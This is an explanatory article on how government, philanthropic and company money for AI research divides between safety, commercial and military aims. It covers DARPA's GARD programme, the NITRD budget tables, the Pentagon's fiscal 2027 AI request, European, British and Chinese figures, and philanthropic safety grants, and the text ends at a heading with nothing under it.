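# How AI research funding is divided between safety, commercial and military aims

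## The funders, their aims and the terms they use

Funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research is the money, computing time and other support that governments, charitable foundations and companies give to people who study or build AI systems. Some funders want AI that does less harm, some want products to sell, and some want an advantage over a military rival. How they divide their support affects which questions researchers study, and results funded for one purpose are often used for another.

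### Who pays, and with what

Governments pay through civilian and defence agencies. In the United States, the civilian agencies include the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and, less obviously, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Highway Administration. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists the last two alongside the Air Force Research Laboratory in its supplement to the president's 2026 budget request. The best-known defence funder of AI is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for speculative research on behalf of the Department of Defense (also known as the Department of War since September 2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), a report for the US Congress, most federal research money supports the particular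 mission of the agency that pays. An agency's mission is therefore a fair first guess at its aim.

Foundations give away private wealth and answer to neither voters nor customers. Companies spend mainly on their own laboratories and staff, but they also pay for university work and take government money, so the same firm can fund one project and receive funding for another.

Support comes in several legal and practical forms:

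- A **grant** pays for a project that the researcher has proposed, usually with little direction from the funder.
- A **contract** buys specified work.
- A **cooperative agreement** resembles a grant, except that the funder takes an active part.
- An **other transaction** is a flexible US form of agreement, closer to a commercial deal than a standard government contract.
- A **prize** pays whoever reaches a stated goal, after they reach it.
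- **Computing time** gives researchers access to processors in place of cash.
- **Equity** buys part of a company, and with it a claim on profits and sometimes a say in decisions.

Government agencies mostly use grants and contracts, and foundations mostly use grants. Equity suits investors who expect a return, although governments and foundations can buy it too. Grants, contracts and equity can all carry a funding condition, a term that the recipient must meet to receive or keep the money.

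### Four aims in one project

Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of unintended goals. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Funding has a commercial aim when the funder seeks profit, and a military or strategic aim when the funder seeks to strengthen armed forces, intelligence services or a state's position against rivals. The first two terms describe the intended effect on AI systems, while the other two describe what the funder hopes to gain. One project can fall under all four.

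One example is DARPA's work on tampering with image recognition. An attacker can make a recognition system misidentify an object by adding faint noise to an image or putting a carefully designed sticker on the object itself. In 2019 most defences stopped one known attack but failed against the next. DARPA sought better ones through *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a solicitation, which is a funder's published call for proposals. For the planned four-year programme, DARPA wanted a theory of why these systems are vulnerable, defences that would work against broad classes of attack, and a realistic way to test those defences. To prevent teams from evaluating their own work, DARPA did not allow a team funded to build defences to run the tests as well.

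The safety aim is easy to find in DARPA's statements. DARPA (2019) called the problem an "acute safety challenge" and cited self-driving car software that read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA (2021) added the manipulation of content recommendations to the possible harms.

DARPA's requirements also called for more capable systems. The agency wanted systems to withstand the ordinary disturbances of real-world operation, and in the second phase it asked for a lower rate of missed detections, which would make a recogniser better at identifying objects.

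Companies had reasons to join DARPA's GARD programme. Intel was the prime contractor on a team with the Georgia Institute of Technology. On its *GARD* programme page, DARPA credits researchers from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago and two other organisations with a set of free tools, including a testbed and a software toolbox that any developer can use to defend a product.

On the military aim, Matt Turek of DARPA described a sticker that might make a system mistake a tank for a school bus, as DefenseScoop reported in *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Turek said DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for military use. Under the solicitation, a team that completed a prototype through an "other transaction" agreement could receive a follow-on production contract.

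The four aims therefore supported the same research, though they may not support the same uses of it. A targeting system that no sticker can fool is less likely to hit a school bus by mistake, but more dangerous to the people it is meant to hit. Whether that counts as less harm depends on whose harm is included. DARPA's *SABER* gives the full name of a later programme on AI robustness as Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, which reflects its narrower stated purpose.

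Official statistics don't show this overlap. *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026), from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, assigns each research activity to a single purpose. It puts nearly everything the Department of Defense sponsors under national defence, even work with a secondary aim such as health, so GARD counts wholly as defence. An early tally of safety funding, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), covered only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and left out mainstream computer science on verification and control. That rule would exclude GARD, although DARPA described it as safety work from the start.

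### From basic research to procurement

Funders also sort work by how close it is to use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the international definitions in its guide to research statistics, the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on research and development describes the codes that US defence budgets use for each kind of work. The computing examples below are the OECD's.

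| Kind of work | US defence code | What it means | Example from computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic research | 6.1 | Seeking new knowledge without a specific application in mind | Properties of general algorithms for large amounts of real-time data |
| Applied research | 6.2 | Seeking new knowledge for a specific practical aim | How spammers operate, in order to reduce spam |
| Development | 6.3 to 6.5, and 6.7 | Using existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes | New application software |
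| Procurement | None; a separate part of the budget | Buying finished systems or services | None: buying is not research |

Codes 6.6 and 6.8 cover management support and software pilot programmes.

The OECD warns against reading the table as a fixed sequence of stages, because development can raise questions for basic research and basic research can lead directly to a product. To classify a project, it suggests asking how soon anyone could apply the results and how wide the range of possible applications is.

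Research labelled "basic" can also have a military purpose. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Activities* describes basic research as work without a specific product as its goal, but in fields "related to long-term national security needs". The OECD calls this kind of work oriented basic research, which a funder supports because it expects the results to help with some broad present or future problem.

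"Development" in a defence budget can include work that a scientist would not recognise as research. Code 6.7 covers upgrades to systems already in the field or approved for full production. It was the largest category in fiscal 2025, while codes 6.1 to 6.3 together made up only 13 percent of the main research and development account. NCSES no longer counts 6.7 as research and development. Treating the Pentagon's development budget as a research budget therefore greatly overstates military research.

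A major weapons programme usually moves from development money to procurement money after a formal decision called Milestone C, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on procurement. In US budget language, procurement covers lasting assets such as aircraft, radios and satellites, and the Defense Department often uses other accounts to buy services. However, a "procurement contract" can pay for research, and was one of the forms of award available under GARD.

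The label "fundamental research" also affects what researchers may publish. In US policy, it means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. DARPA expected GARD teams to do fundamental research and planned no limits on publishing it. If results were likely to reveal how critical military systems perform, teams would need DARPA's permission to publish them.

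Budget figures have stages too. The request is what a government asks its legislature for, the enacted figure is what the legislature grants, and the actual is the final figure reported afterwards. Agencies commit the money by signing contracts (an obligation) and later pay it out (an outlay), often in a different year. The $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 that DefenseScoop reported was a request, so listing it as spending would be a mistake.

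### The two meanings of dual use

People use "dual use" for two different properties, which *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) compares.

In the older sense of "dual-use", found in US export rules, an item is dual-use if it has civil uses as well as military uses, terrorist uses or uses involving weapons of mass destruction. Software that can identify pedestrians or tanks is dual-use in this sense, which does not imply any wrongdoing.

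The second meaning of "dual use" contrasts benefit with harm and developed in biology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis take it from the Fink Report, a 2004 study by the US National Research Council. It covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that someone could divert to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security, usually called dual use research of concern. In 2005 scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and a few years later others altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between mammals. Both groups gave public health as their reason, but the worry was that their work might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, even without military involvement.

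Grinbaum and Adomaitis reject a looser definition under which anything usable for good or bad counts, because it would include kitchen knives. They suggest a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm as one possible criterion and argue that research on powerful generative AI meets the standard for concern. Such a standard is difficult to apply to individual projects.

A technology can have either property without the other. Scheduling software that an army adopts for its lorries has civil and military uses but worries hardly anyone, whereas the influenza work was alarming even though it had no military customer. GARD had both properties to some extent. Its results were suited to both cars and tanks, and its test team had to maintain a library of working attacks, which an attacker could also use. DARPA barred the teams from inventing new attacks and limited them to published ones.

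Repurposing means using research results for an end other than the one they were funded for, whereas dual use is a property that research has before anyone acts on it. Repurposing can go in either direction between military and civilian use. The mathematician John McCarthy developed the programming language LISP at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where a military-funded laboratory supported his AI project. LISP later became the scripting language of AutoCAD, a commercial design program, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

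### How the balance of funders shifted

The Rockefeller Foundation funded the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. McCarthy asked for $13,500 for two months. The Rockefeller Archive Center records that the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it a "modest gamble". Companies covered their own researchers' costs.

The US Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that many regard as the first successful AI program. This was normal for American science in the 1950s, when military agencies supplied about 80 percent of all federal research and development money, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Military funding for AI grew in 1962, when DARPA (then called ARPA) opened an office for information processing. The National Research Council found that DARPA provided most of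 the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

DARPA's expectations of researchers changed over time. J.C.R. Licklider, who first ran the office, justified AI as a key to advanced command-and-control systems, but for ten to fifteen years the leading researchers could treat their work as having no immediate applications. DARPA later moved towards applied research tied to military uses. The funder was the same throughout, so a funder's name is weak evidence of how tightly it directs the work.

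Companies took the lead in the following decades. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* summarises findings on this change that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science*. About 70 percent of people with a doctorate in AI were taking jobs in industry, up from 20 percent two decades earlier. US agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021, the same amount Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019. Of the 95 notable AI models from 2025 listed in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry made 87 and academia made one. The models were hand-picked, so the list shows who builds leading systems but is weak evidence of who does AI research in general.

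Philanthropic money for safety arrived late and in small amounts. In 2014, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all the work described as AI safety, and together they spent $1.75 million. Grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, then helped to spread the work to universities, and by 2016 more than 50 organisations were spending about $6.6 million. Google's 2019 spending on DeepMind was more than 200 times as much. The difference would still have been very large under a wider definition of safety.

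The rise of private money weakens one of the main tools for steering research, because funders can set terms only for those who want their money. Rules on dual use research of concern work largely through government funding, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out, and the main developers of generative AI do not depend on it.

### The order of the decisions

Anyone who has to divide AI research money, or judge how others have divided it, first needs to know how much governments spend on civilian and military AI, and how much money and research effort goes to safety. It makes sense to ask how large the safety share should be only after these amounts are known. Governments and foundations then turn the shares into programmes, each using its own procedure, and have to consider how military or company money may affect the research it supports.

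After that, the decisions concern individual projects. The funder screens a proposal for both kinds of dual use, reviews it before releasing money, and writes terms that limit later use. Once there are results, researchers and funders must decide what to disclose about who funded the work and about any dangerous findings. In practice, funders don't always follow this order, since a worrying review can make them reconsider their choice of programme.

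## Counting government money for civilian and military AI

The Pentagon asked for $58.5 billion for AI and related command systems in fiscal 2027. A year earlier, the White House had asked for $1.8 billion for AI research across the whole federal government, including the Pentagon. Both figures come from official budget documents, and they differ so much mainly because they count different things. (A US fiscal year takes its name from the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.)

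Making a count that other people can check involves five steps:

1. Choose a definition of AI. A narrow one covers only programmes whose main subject is AI, while a wide one adds the AI part of robotics, medical data analysis and other fields.
2. Choose a budget stage (request, enacted or actual) and use it for every line.
3. Separate research from procurement, and both from construction and running costs.
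4. Assign each line an aim, from the agency's mission or, more accurately, from the project descriptions.
5. Remove double counting, which happens when two documents, or two tables in the same document, include the same money.

### The federal research count

The most convenient starting point is the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (the NITRD supplement), published in May 2026. In it, two dozen federal bodies sort their computing research into 12 subject categories, including AI. The table shows the amounts for AI in millions of dollars, with shares calculated from the agency figures.

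| Core AI research | Fiscal 2024, actual | Fiscal 2025, estimated | Fiscal 2026, requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Department, without DARPA | 359.4 | 429.9 | 340.3 |
| DARPA | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 60.0 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| All other agencies | 1,495.3 | 1,523.7 | 1,169.6 |
| **Total** | **2,237.0** | **2,357.4** | **1,834.0** |
| Share of the Defense Department and DARPA | 30.5% | 32.0% | 31.7% |
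| Share with the nuclear agency added | 33.2% | 35.4% | 36.2% |

DARPA reports its budget separately from the rest of the Defense Department, so the department's own row for fiscal 2026 leaves out about two-fifths of its AI research. The National Nuclear Security Administration is also easy to miss, because it looks after the country's nuclear weapons but is part of the Department of Energy. Counting it as military is reasonable, though it also works to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and the table doesn't divide its AI money between the two jobs.

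The three columns show different budget stages. "Actual" here means the final amount that Congress allowed agencies to commit. The 2025 column is based on enacted appropriations, and the 2026 column shows what the president requested in May 2025. Congress has since passed appropriations for fiscal 2026, but the supplement still shows the request.

The apparent 22 percent fall in AI research funding between 2025 and 2026 is hard to interpret. The National Science and Technology Council attributes falls of this kind across its categories partly to a drive to save money. It also says that requests in high-priority fields tend to be lower than later figures, because agencies end up funding more proposals. That would mean some of the fall comes from comparing a request with an enacted budget.

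The military share is more reliable than the totals because, within any one year, the military figure and the total are at the same stage of the budget process. One-off money can still distort it. The Defense Department's 2025 figure includes $100 million of supplemental funding, which Congress provides on top of regular appropriations. Without any supplemental money, the share for the department and DARPA would be 31.6 percent in 2024, 29.0 percent in 2025 and 31.7 percent in 2026. These figures show no sign that the military is taking over federal AI research or retreating from it.

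### Why the same document gives $2.8 billion

The supplement also gives a larger total for fiscal 2026, $2,822.8 million, based on a wider definition of AI. This total adds $988.8 million, the agencies' estimate of the AI part of projects in the other 11 categories, to the $1,834.0 million of core AI research. The National Institutes of Health, for example, puts much of its computing research under large-scale data, because data is the main subject even where the work also advances AI.

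The extra $988.8 million already appears in full under those other categories, so adding it to the $7.8 billion total for all computing research would count it twice.

The wider definition makes federal AI research look more civilian, because the National Institutes of Health account for $576.3 million of the extra money and the Defense Department for only $54.0 million. Including robotics makes it look more military. The supplement lists intelligent robotics and autonomous systems as a separate category, and the Defense Department accounts for $197.0 million of that category's $278.7 million in the 2026 request.

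| Definition of AI, fiscal 2026 request | Total, $ million | Defense Department and DARPA | With the nuclear agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core AI | 1,834.0 | 31.7% | 36.2% |
| Core AI and AI work in other categories | 2,822.8 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Core AI and all robotics and autonomy | 2,112.7 | 36.9% | 40.9% |

The military share of the same request ranges from under 23 percent to almost 41 percent, depending on how it is counted. Someone could therefore make the government look peaceful or warlike using only accurate figures.

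The core count is the best of these for comparing agencies. The 22.5 percent figure is less reliable because the table of extra AI work has no row for DARPA, which planned to spend $1,001.2 million on electronics and $195.6 million on cybersecurity in fiscal 2026. Either none of that work advances AI, or DARPA did not estimate the part that does. The second seems more likely, so the true share under the wide definition is probably higher than 22.5 percent.

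Assigning aims by agency also causes errors in both directions, because a count by agency is good evidence of who controls the money but weaker evidence of what it is for. The Defense Department's row includes the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds civilian flood defences as well as military facilities. The National Science and Technology Council describes all federal AI research, including the National Science Foundation's, as intended to "help achieve U.S. global dominance in AI". By that description, the whole $1.8 billion could qualify as strategic funding.

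### The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request

The larger figures come from a different process. The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, made up of $1.1 trillion in discretionary money, which Congress grants in annual appropriations acts, and $350 billion in mandatory money, which Congress provides through other laws. The administration hoped to get the mandatory money through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority.

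The government technology publication MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request included $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, which connects the sensors, commanders and weapons of the different armed services. Of this, $46 billion was for a "sovereign AI arsenal". *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists another $6.8 billion for putting AI into platforms, systems and workflows. The Pentagon also asked for about $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

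Most of this money was in the mandatory request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes what it would buy:

| Item | $ billion | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Government-owned computing, regional computing centres and portable units for use in the field |
| Drones: purchases | 16.9 | Unmanned systems for air, sea and land |
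| Drones: defence against them | 14.4 | Interceptors and other protection for more than 250 sites |
| Drones: logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, containers and transport |
| Drones: collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software that lets many machines work together, with testing |
| Drones: force generation | 4.3 | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| AI "pace-setting projects" | 0.5 | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

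Judging from these descriptions, only collaborative autonomy and the pace-setting projects are mainly for developing new AI capabilities. Together they make up $5.0 billion of the $102.5 billion. The rest is mostly for equipment, buildings, supplies and people. Some of it could support research, since the planned computing centres would train AI models as well as run them.

Published figures for the AI arsenal differ even when the request is sorted by budget account. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists it at $29.5 billion, well below $46 billion. The Service counted only procurement and research accounts, so the remaining $16.5 billion is probably in operations, construction or classified accounts. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) also gives $29.5 billion. Defence Blog, a military news site, reported $4.2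 billion, which covers a single procurement line.

If those figures are right, at least $25 billion for computing infrastructure is listed as research and development. Counting it as AI research would make the construction of computing centres the federal government's largest AI research programme, many times the size of everything in the NITRD tables.

It is tempting to divide $58.5 billion by $1.8 billion and conclude that the military gets 32 times as much as civilian AI research. The division fails for several reasons:

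- The $1.8 billion is for fiscal 2026 and the $58.5 billion for fiscal 2027.
- The $1.8 billion covers research, while the $58.5 billion is mostly for infrastructure.
- The $1.8 billion already contains $582.1 million for the Defense Department and DARPA, so it isn't a civilian figure.
- The $58.5 billion includes command systems that may contain little AI.
- The Pentagon describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment, whereas the research figure is for one year.

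It would be fair to compare the Pentagon's spending on AI infrastructure with that of civilian agencies, or to compare their spending on research. The nearest research figure in the fiscal 2027 request is $25.7 billion for defence science and technology, but that includes hypersonic defence, batteries and nuclear energy. The figure also doesn't show differences between the services. MeriTalk reported that the Army's science and technology request fell to $2.9 billion from about $4 billion a year earlier, while its total budget request rose by almost a quarter. A military can therefore plan to spend far more on technology while spending less on early research.

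The request includes $20.6 billion for defence against drones, of which $14.4 billion is also part of the $53.6 billion drone programme. Adding the two figures would count that $14.4 billion twice.

### What Congress has enacted

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the AI and autonomy increases in the fiscal 2027 request. A stopgap law, Public Law 119-103, was funding the government until 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend that funding to 19 March 2027. Another pending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would authorise defence spending, but the money itself usually comes from a separate appropriation.

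The drone request would fund the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that develops and fields large numbers of unmanned systems. Only $1.0 billion of the request was discretionary, and the other $53.6 billion was mandatory. The Congressional Research Service reviewed congressional action up to 3 September and found that the House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee had backed the $1.0 billion in full. It recorded no amount in their bills for the AI arsenal, which the Pentagon had requested entirely as mandatory money.

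The Senate Appropriations Committee's November bill, summarised in *Defense, 2027*, moves nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into regular annual funding across the whole defence budget. It includes an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group and $2 billion for the task force that defends against drones. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists less for the same two bodies, at $1 billion and $1.4 billion. Both chambers are discussing a few billion dollars in regular annual funding for autonomous warfare, a small fraction of what the Pentagon wants.

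The rest depends on reconciliation, which has become less likely. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that in October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation. *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026) listed both defence funding and reconciliation as unfinished business for Congress after the November elections. Then Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen". *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that he left room for a smaller bill to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had created in the defence budget. Drones and AI would have to compete with that shortfall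 for money from the smaller bill.

The request differs greatly from the previous year's funding. The autonomous warfare group had $225 million in fiscal 2026, according to a speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Defence Blog reported that the enacted budget for that year included no money in the procurement line for sovereign AI infrastructure.

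A reconciliation law does not show how much the Pentagon spends in a given year. Congress passed one in 2025 with about $152 billion for national defence. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that almost a year later, agencies had committed only 50 percent of the defence money. A count of AI funding based on enacted totals can therefore be twice the amount committed. The committee also objects that stopgap laws extend programmes funded by annual appropriations but not those funded through reconciliation.

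### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Figures for other governments are harder to fit into the five steps. The ones below come from different years and cover different things, so they give a sense of scale but can't be used to rank the governments.

The European Commission aims to spend €1 billion a year on AI through two programmes, Horizon Europe for research and Digital Europe for the use of digital technology. The 2021 law that set up Horizon Europe limited it to civilian applications. Military research has its own programme, the European Defence Fund, which began with about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, roughly one-third for research and two-thirds for development. That fund pays for every kind of defence technology, and its overall budget does not specify how much goes to AI.

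The EU's separate programmes make its civilian money easier to identify than America's, but they don't include what member states spend from their national budgets. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" a much larger sum, €200 billion. Most of that is private investment that the Commission hopes to attract, so the total doesn't belong in a count of public money.

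The British government's 2025 Spending Review set aside £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which covers computing infrastructure and AI adoption as well as research. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review committed more than £1 billion to a "digital targeting web" linking sensors and weapons, and called for at least 10 percent of the equipment budget to go to novel technologies. Neither sum is an AI research budget, so dividing one by the other would repeat the mistake of comparing the NITRD total with the Pentagon request.

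China publishes nothing equivalent to the NITRD tables, so outsiders have to estimate its spending. Two studies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, show how they do it.

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold used open sources to estimate China's public spending on AI research and development, extrapolating where records were missing. They estimated that it was roughly $2 billion to $8 billion in 2018, including military work. The range is wide because they had to make many assumptions, and they had only low to moderate confidence in it. They were more confident that China was not spending the tens of billions of dollars a year that some American commentators had claimed.

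For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy searched more than 66,000 purchasing records from China's armed forces and defence companies in 2020 and identified 343 contracts related to AI equipment. From these they estimated that the Chinese military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems and equipment. The estimate covers procurement and depends on contracts that the Chinese military was willing to make public.

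The two Chinese estimates can't be added together because they cover different years and may overlap where a contract paid for development. Both are too old to show what China spends now. They are still useful for their methods, which someone could repeat with newer records, and for the warning about large figures that aren't based on any method.

### What classified budgets hide

Secrecy also affects the American count. The National Security Agency and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US spy agencies, both take part in NITRD, but neither has a row in its tables. The Congressional Research Service leaves classified funding out of its comparison of the Pentagon's request with the bills in Congress. The Department of War published almost nothing about the $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" except the amount, so an outsider can't tell whether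 that money is for research or procurement, or whether any of it would make AI systems safer.

Leaving out classified AI research probably makes the military and intelligence share look smaller than it is, because most of that research serves the armed forces and intelligence agencies. If classified AI research equalled the $582.1 million that the Defense Department and DARPA openly requested for fiscal 2026, their combined share of core AI research would rise from 31.7 percent to 48.2 percent. Nobody outside the government knows whether the real amount is a tenth of that or several times as much, so the 31.7 percent is best quoted as a share of unclassified research.

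## Counting the money and papers that go to safety

NITRD's tables of federal research have no row for safety, so estimating safety's share of AI research requires other sources. One can add up grants from funders who say they pay for safety, or count published papers. The two methods give very different impressions of who pays for the work, and both depend on how safety research is defined.

### What philanthropists give

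Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders with their totals. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, includes itself in the list, which it last updated on 1 November 2026. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the bottom row is the sum of Manifund's figures.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's own projection |
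| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A plan to give "up to" this amount |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
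| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funds | 7 | 33 | Part-year totals and estimates |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The 2025 total is about a quarter of the $2.4 billion that US agencies estimated for core AI research in fiscal 2025. This comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't show what share of AI research funding goes to safety. Adding up grants can't show that share either, because nobody has a reliable worldwide total for AI research.

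Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total. Manifund reached its figure of $409 million by adding up every 2025 grant in two of Coefficient's public funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other ways of bringing people into the subject). Using that figure instead lowers the 2025 total to $508 million.

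Coefficient Giving's own series is better for measuring growth because it keeps to one definition. It rises from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion projected for 2026. The foundation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports growth of over 50 percent in 2025, but that figure covers everything the foundation supports, including global health and farm animal welfare. AI commitments more than doubled that year.

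Roughly half of the $1 billion projection can be traced. By mid-October, Coefficient's two public lists showed $287 million for 2026. The lists left out three grants: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend); more than $70 million for Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Adding these brings the traceable amount to about $527 million.

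### Repeated money, pledges and other causes

Some of the money in the table appears twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants itself. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid out $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Even if all the money BlueDot gives away came from Coefficient, these overlaps would total about $16 million, less than 1 percent of the 2026 total.

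Double counting gets much worse when someone adds recipients' announcements to funders' totals. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI announced over $30 million of commitments from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Most of that is a single Coefficient grant of $28.7 million, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). The table's 2025 column already includes that grant. A count should add up either what the original donors gave or what the final recipients received.

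The same grant covers three years, or about $9.6 million a year. Coefficient's annual figures are commitments, and other large grants also cover more than one year. Redwood's $70 million is for two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, will receive $68 million over three. Commitments show how fast a funder is expanding, but they overstate what researchers can spend in the year they are made.

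Pledges are even weaker evidence. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the money did not seem to have materialised and that the announcement had disappeared from the fund's website. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". By November it had published no list of recipients. Across all its programmes, it had announced $815 million in commitments and paid out nearly $200 million by late September. As with government budgets, a count should use figures from the same stage throughout, such as commitments or payments.

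Totals can also include money for other causes. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its focus areas, which include animal welfare and work on reason and democracy as well as AI. Longview directed over $75 million in 2025 across all its causes, so using that number for AI safety would make the figure in its row too high by at least a few million dollars.

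Even money that is plainly for AI safety may not pay for research. Of the $9.15 million that BlueDot had given by November 2026, $5.65 million went to people changing careers to work on AI safety or biosecurity. Coefficient doesn't separate field-building from research in its $351 million. The $566 million therefore measures philanthropic support for the field, and only part of it, of unknown size, pays for research.

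Estimates for a single funder can also change substantially within months. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million by doubling half a year's growth in a running total. The November edition lowered the estimate to $200 million. Manifund, which publishes the bulletin, also runs Trace, a database of individual grants. Software assigns most of Trace's cause labels, and staff guess totals for funders that don't report them. Trace lists $25 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, while the bulletin lists $40 million.

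### Public money for safety

Governments fund safety through dedicated institutes and ordinary research agencies. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. The institute now runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for outside researchers.

The £27 million shouldn't be counted as public money, because the Alignment Project pools contributions from several sources. Manifund names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among the backers. The amount each backer gave is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much British taxpayers provided or how much already appears in the philanthropic table.

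The chipmaker Nvidia has also committed computing time to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It values the contribution at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. That is nearly as much as Longview's entire row for 2025, but Nvidia is valuing its own product, so the contribution belongs on a separate line from cash.

American programmes are similarly mixed. In 2023 and 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. NSF now runs AI Forge with DARPA, in cooperation with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It funds university work on interpretability (finding out how a model produces its output), control, robustness and assurance. The second round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million. As with GARD, someone counting by agency could record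 DARPA's part as military.

These amounts are too incomplete to add up to a government total. They cover different years, and some are budgets for institutes while others are grants to outsiders. They also leave out safety research inside general programmes, where much of it may be, judging by the paper counts.

### What companies disclose

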